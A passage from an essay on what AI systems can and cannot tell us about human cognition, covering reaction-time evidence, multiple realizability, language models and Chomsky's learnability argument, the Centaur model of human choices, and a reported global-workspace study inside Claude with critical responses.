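The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this condition explicit in *Psychological Explanation* (1968). He called a machine weakly equivalent to a person if it behaves in the same way, and strongly equivalent if the same kinds of process produce the behaviour. A machine that is only weakly equivalent doesn't explain the person. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn worked out how psychologists might tell the difference. One of his main suggestions was to measure how long people take to do a task.

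Saul Sternberg had done a suitable experiment in 1966. He showed people a short list of digits, then one more digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. For a list of n digits, the average time to answer was about

397 + 38n milliseconds

so people took about 473 milliseconds with two digits and 625 with six. A program could solve this with ten switches, one for each digit, by looking only at the relevant switch. Its answers would be right, but it would take the same time for any list, so it can't be how people do the task. A program that checks the list one digit at a time fits much better. Even so, later psychologists showed that a search of all the digits at once can give the same straight line if it slows down as the list gets longer. Timing can therefore rule out a process more easily than it can establish one.

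Pylyshyn added that a delay may come from what people believe rather than from how their minds work. People who imagine a map and move their attention from one place to another take longer when the places are further apart. He suspected they were acting out what they know about looking at real maps. When he asked them only for the direction from one place to the other, distance made no difference to how long they took.

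The makers of an AGI would want right answers, preferably fast ones, so they would have little reason to reproduce human delays and mistakes. But those delays and mistakes are among the best clues to how people think. A machine that never forgot a digit, for example, might be an excellent AGI without explaining much about human memory.

### One way of thinking or many

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very different from ours. Philosophers call the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same ability multiple realizability. If intelligence is multiply realizable, we may learn nothing about how human intelligence works from how an AGI works.

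Deutsch seems to disagree. He writes that all thinking entities, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge "in fundamentally the same way", which he takes to follow from Popper's argument that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. He concludes that we would need ideas such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality to understand an AGI. If he is right, anyone who knew how an AGI thinks would already know the most important facts about how people think.

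A lot depends on the word "fundamentally". Even if every thinker has to make guesses and reject the bad ones, they may do both in different ways. One might picture a falling lift, while another might run a million simulations. Deutsch says that nobody yet knows how people produce their guesses, so he can't yet know that there is only one way to do it.

He also argues from the universality of computation that people can think whatever an AGI can, if they have enough time and memory. That shows that the two could reach the same ideas, but they might do so by different methods, just as a pocket calculator and a clerk with an abacus can do the same sums in different ways.

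But multiple realizability is harder to show than to assert. The number of mechanisms that work depends on how demanding the task is. Octopuses and people evolved their eyes separately, yet both have a lens that focuses an image on a light-sensitive layer, probably because optics allows few other ways to get a sharp picture in a small space. But our nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which gives us a blind spot, while an octopus's fibres run behind the cells, so it has none. Someone who had studied only octopuses would correctly expect our eyes to have lenses, but wouldn't expect the blind spots.

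So Deutsch and Putnam may both be right, about different levels of description. In a small example of this, the networks seemed to add by different methods until other researchers described both as versions of one plan. For an AGI, we would have to find out which of its features are like the lens. Three recent attempts to learn about people from language models suggest how hard that is.

### Language models and Chomsky

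The question form of "The boy who is smiling is hungry" is "Is the boy who is smiling hungry?" A child who moved the first "is" to the front would say "Is the boy who smiling is hungry?", but children almost never make this mistake. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they hear too few examples to learn the correct rule from experience, so they must be born with some knowledge of how sentences are built.

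In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models had undermined this approach. The models learn from text to produce grammatical sentences, without built-in rules of grammar. He also thought they should count as theories of language because they are precise, they make predictions, and researchers can compare them with one another.

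This also bears on Deutsch's claim, because he says people learn language by conjecture and criticism. If a program picks up grammar through small adjustments to its weights, there seem to be at least two ways to learn grammar. Deutsch could answer that he was talking only about things that think, but if he excludes every machine that learns differently from people, no machine could ever count against his claim.

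Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied to Piantadosi the same year in *Why linguistics will thrive in the 21st century*. They objected that a scientific theory has to provide an explanation that people can interpret, and that a system can learn the facts of a language without explaining them. A French child, for example, masters French grammar without being able to give a theory of it. They also compared language models to aeroplanes, which in their view tell us little about how birds fly. The comparison is weaker than they intended, because the circulation theory of lift applies to a gliding gull as well as to an aeroplane, although flapping needs more explanation.

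Their better objection is about quantity. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and word fragments, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words before the early teens. Chomsky wanted to explain how children learn language from so little, and a machine that needs thousands of times as much doesn't explain that. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on under ten million words of speech to young children, and the networks tended to form questions by the wrong rule, the one that moves the first "is". But some entrants in BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to at most 100 million words, have done well on broad tests of grammar. The original argument may therefore hold in a weaker form, in which children need some useful bias but not necessarily a built-in grammar.

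In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that language models can't replace linguistic theory but that linguists can learn a great deal from them. The models show, for example, that a grammar whose rules hold to varying degrees can be learned from use. They can also serve, like fruit flies in genetics, as simple systems for experiments that nobody could do on people.

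Misra and Mahowald (2024) did one of these experiments on the English phrase "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural. They removed every sentence of this kind from a model's training text and retrained the model. It still preferred the phrase to scrambled versions, apparently because it had learned from related but more common phrases such as "a few days". The experiment is useful because researchers couldn't edit a child's language input this way. It shows that indirect evidence can be enough for one kind of learner, and suggests looking for the same kind of learning in children.

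A working machine is therefore much better at refuting claims about people than at establishing them. If someone says that nothing could learn grammar without inborn rules, one machine that learns it without them is a counterexample, even if nobody understands how the machine works. To show that children learn the same way, researchers would also have to train the machine on what children hear and check that it learns as quickly and makes the same mistakes.

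### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to match human behavior more directly in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other subjects, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then built a model called Centaur by adding a small number of adjustable weights to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and training the new weights to predict what each person chose next.

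They tested it on participants it hadn't seen. If a model gives probability p to the choice that a person actually makes, its loss is −ln p, so a lower loss is better. The averages were:

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, designed for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and when they gave it kinds of problem that weren't in its training data.

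In 1990, Newell called for a unified theory of cognition, since psychologists had separate theories for almost every task. Binz and colleagues present Centaur, a model that predicts human behaviour across many tasks, as a first step towards one. They also showed how Centaur might help to find such a theory. They took a task where people chose between products using expert reviews, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple written rule didn't. They used these cases to improve the rule until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The explanation of people's choices in that task is the improved rule, which Centaur helped them to find.

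The critics doubt that Centaur does the tasks in anything like the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, gave it a test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, and Centaur could repeat 256. This is a failure of strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense. It doesn't conflict with Centaur's good scores, because a model can predict people's ordinary choices very well without sharing the limits that shape them.

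Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), removed or replaced the instructions. In one version, they told Centaur to answer with the letter J every time. A participant who understood this would answer J every time, so their answers would be a poor prediction of what the original participants had chosen. Centaur still predicted the original choices, and on some tasks it still did better than the specialised models. It must have been using patterns in the answers. If somebody has pressed the same key on nine of the last ten turns, that key is a good guess for the next turn, whatever the experiment is about. But Centaur generally predicted best with the real instructions, so it was probably using them as well.

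Centaur can use these patterns only because it is given a real person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that when it had to generate whole sessions, building on its own choices, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. A theory of human minds ought to be able to generate human-like behaviour without being given a person's earlier choices.

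Llama predicted people about as well as the specialised models did, even before being trained on the experiments, presumably because people wrote so much of its training text. An AGI trained on similar text might also predict people very well, and its makers could easily mistake this for evidence that it works as people do.

### A workspace inside Claude

The third case starts from the machine's internals. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processes that run without our noticing, such as those that recognise a face or keep us upright. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared "workspace", which makes it available to all these processes. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. In this theory, being conscious of something means having it available in this way.

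In July 2026, a team at Anthropic reported something similar inside Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). The team investigated whether some of the model's internal states do the jobs that the theory gives to the workspace. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

At each layer of a language model, the current state is a long list of numbers, which later layers read and add to. Let h be this list at some middle layer and z the list at the final layer, which determines the next piece of text. The researchers calculated how much a small change in each number of h changes z, now or later in the text, and averaged over a thousand passages:

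J = average of ∂z/∂h

A fixed table W turns z into a score for every word or piece of a word. So the scores

W × J × h

After some rescaling, the results show which words the middle layer makes the model more likely to say at some point. Only a few words stand out at any one time. The part of the model's state that these words account for, which the researchers call the J-space, never makes up more than 10 per cent of the variation in that state.

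Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70 per cent of the time.

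Another experiment gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The J-space evidently matters for reporting on the language and reasoning about it, but not for using it. Similarly, people can speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

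When the ten most active words at each point were removed across most of the middle layers, Claude got almost no questions with a hidden step right. It could still judge the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Anthropic's public summary says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which goes further than these results. Claude coped much better with school maths problems when it could write out the steps, as people with a poor memory do with pencil and paper.

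### What the workspace says about people

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the result is close to trivial. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he points out that the researchers defined the J-space by what the model is disposed to report, then announced that its contents were reportable and useful. He also mentions that an early outside analysis of open models didn't find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers that Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5, though he doesn't want to rely on it heavily.

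His objection is right about reportability, because the method builds it in. It is weaker against the swaps, because the definition doesn't guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" will change the number of legs the model gives, while replacing Spanish with French leaves the prose unchanged. Neel Nanda says in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that he has reproduced the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but leaves open whether it resembles a global workspace.

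In the same collection of invited responses, Patrick Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the word "workspace" tends to run together:

- some of the model's internal states are available for report and flexible reasoning;
- these states form a single stream, with shared machinery that controls what gets in and what it affects;
- the stream connects specialised modules, as the workspace in the theory does.

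Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. There is very little evidence for the third, because nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of modules. If the global workspace theory is true of people, a theory of human minds would need all three claims.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory, are more enthusiastic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking, one that brains and machines both arrive at. A workspace would then be like the lens discussed above, rather than the blind spot. Nobody designed a workspace into Claude, which supports their suggestion.

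This is weaker evidence about people than it looks, for two reasons. First, octopuses evolved their eyes independently of ours, but Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about what people were thinking. Second, Nanda gives a general reason to expect a store like this in any network that reasons in several steps. To work out (3 + 4) × 2, the network has to keep the 7 somewhere, and it makes sense to keep it in a form that many other parts can use. If networks would have such a store whether or not brains have a workspace, finding one in a network should hardly change anyone's opinion about brains.

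The differences may be more informative. In the theory, loops between distant regions of the brain sustain activity in its workspace. Claude has no such loops within a single pass from its first layer to its last, yet it can still report an intermediate result and reason with it. So those two abilities don't always require such loops, even if the human brain depends on them. This again rules out a possible claim about what is necessary, but doesn't explain how people do it.

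Dehaene and Naccache complained that an early draft didn't show ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. The early layers followed the proportions smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through, the model's state jumped to one country or the other. That looks like ignition, although any system that must settle on one reading of an ambiguous word might do the same. The model's capacity matches the human workspace less closely. It can have around 25 words active at once, which Dehaene and Naccache think amount to about six separate ideas, while people can usually hold three or four items in working memory.

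Their theory also predicts that the brain has special workspace neurons with long fibres. In Claude, the same units carry the contents of the J-space and everything else. Dehaene and Naccache expect that brains evolved dedicated cells because they have physical constraints that computers don't, but they now want to check whether neurons at the front of the brain overlap in the way Claude's units do. Studying a machine can suggest this question, but researchers will have to record from people and animals to answer it.
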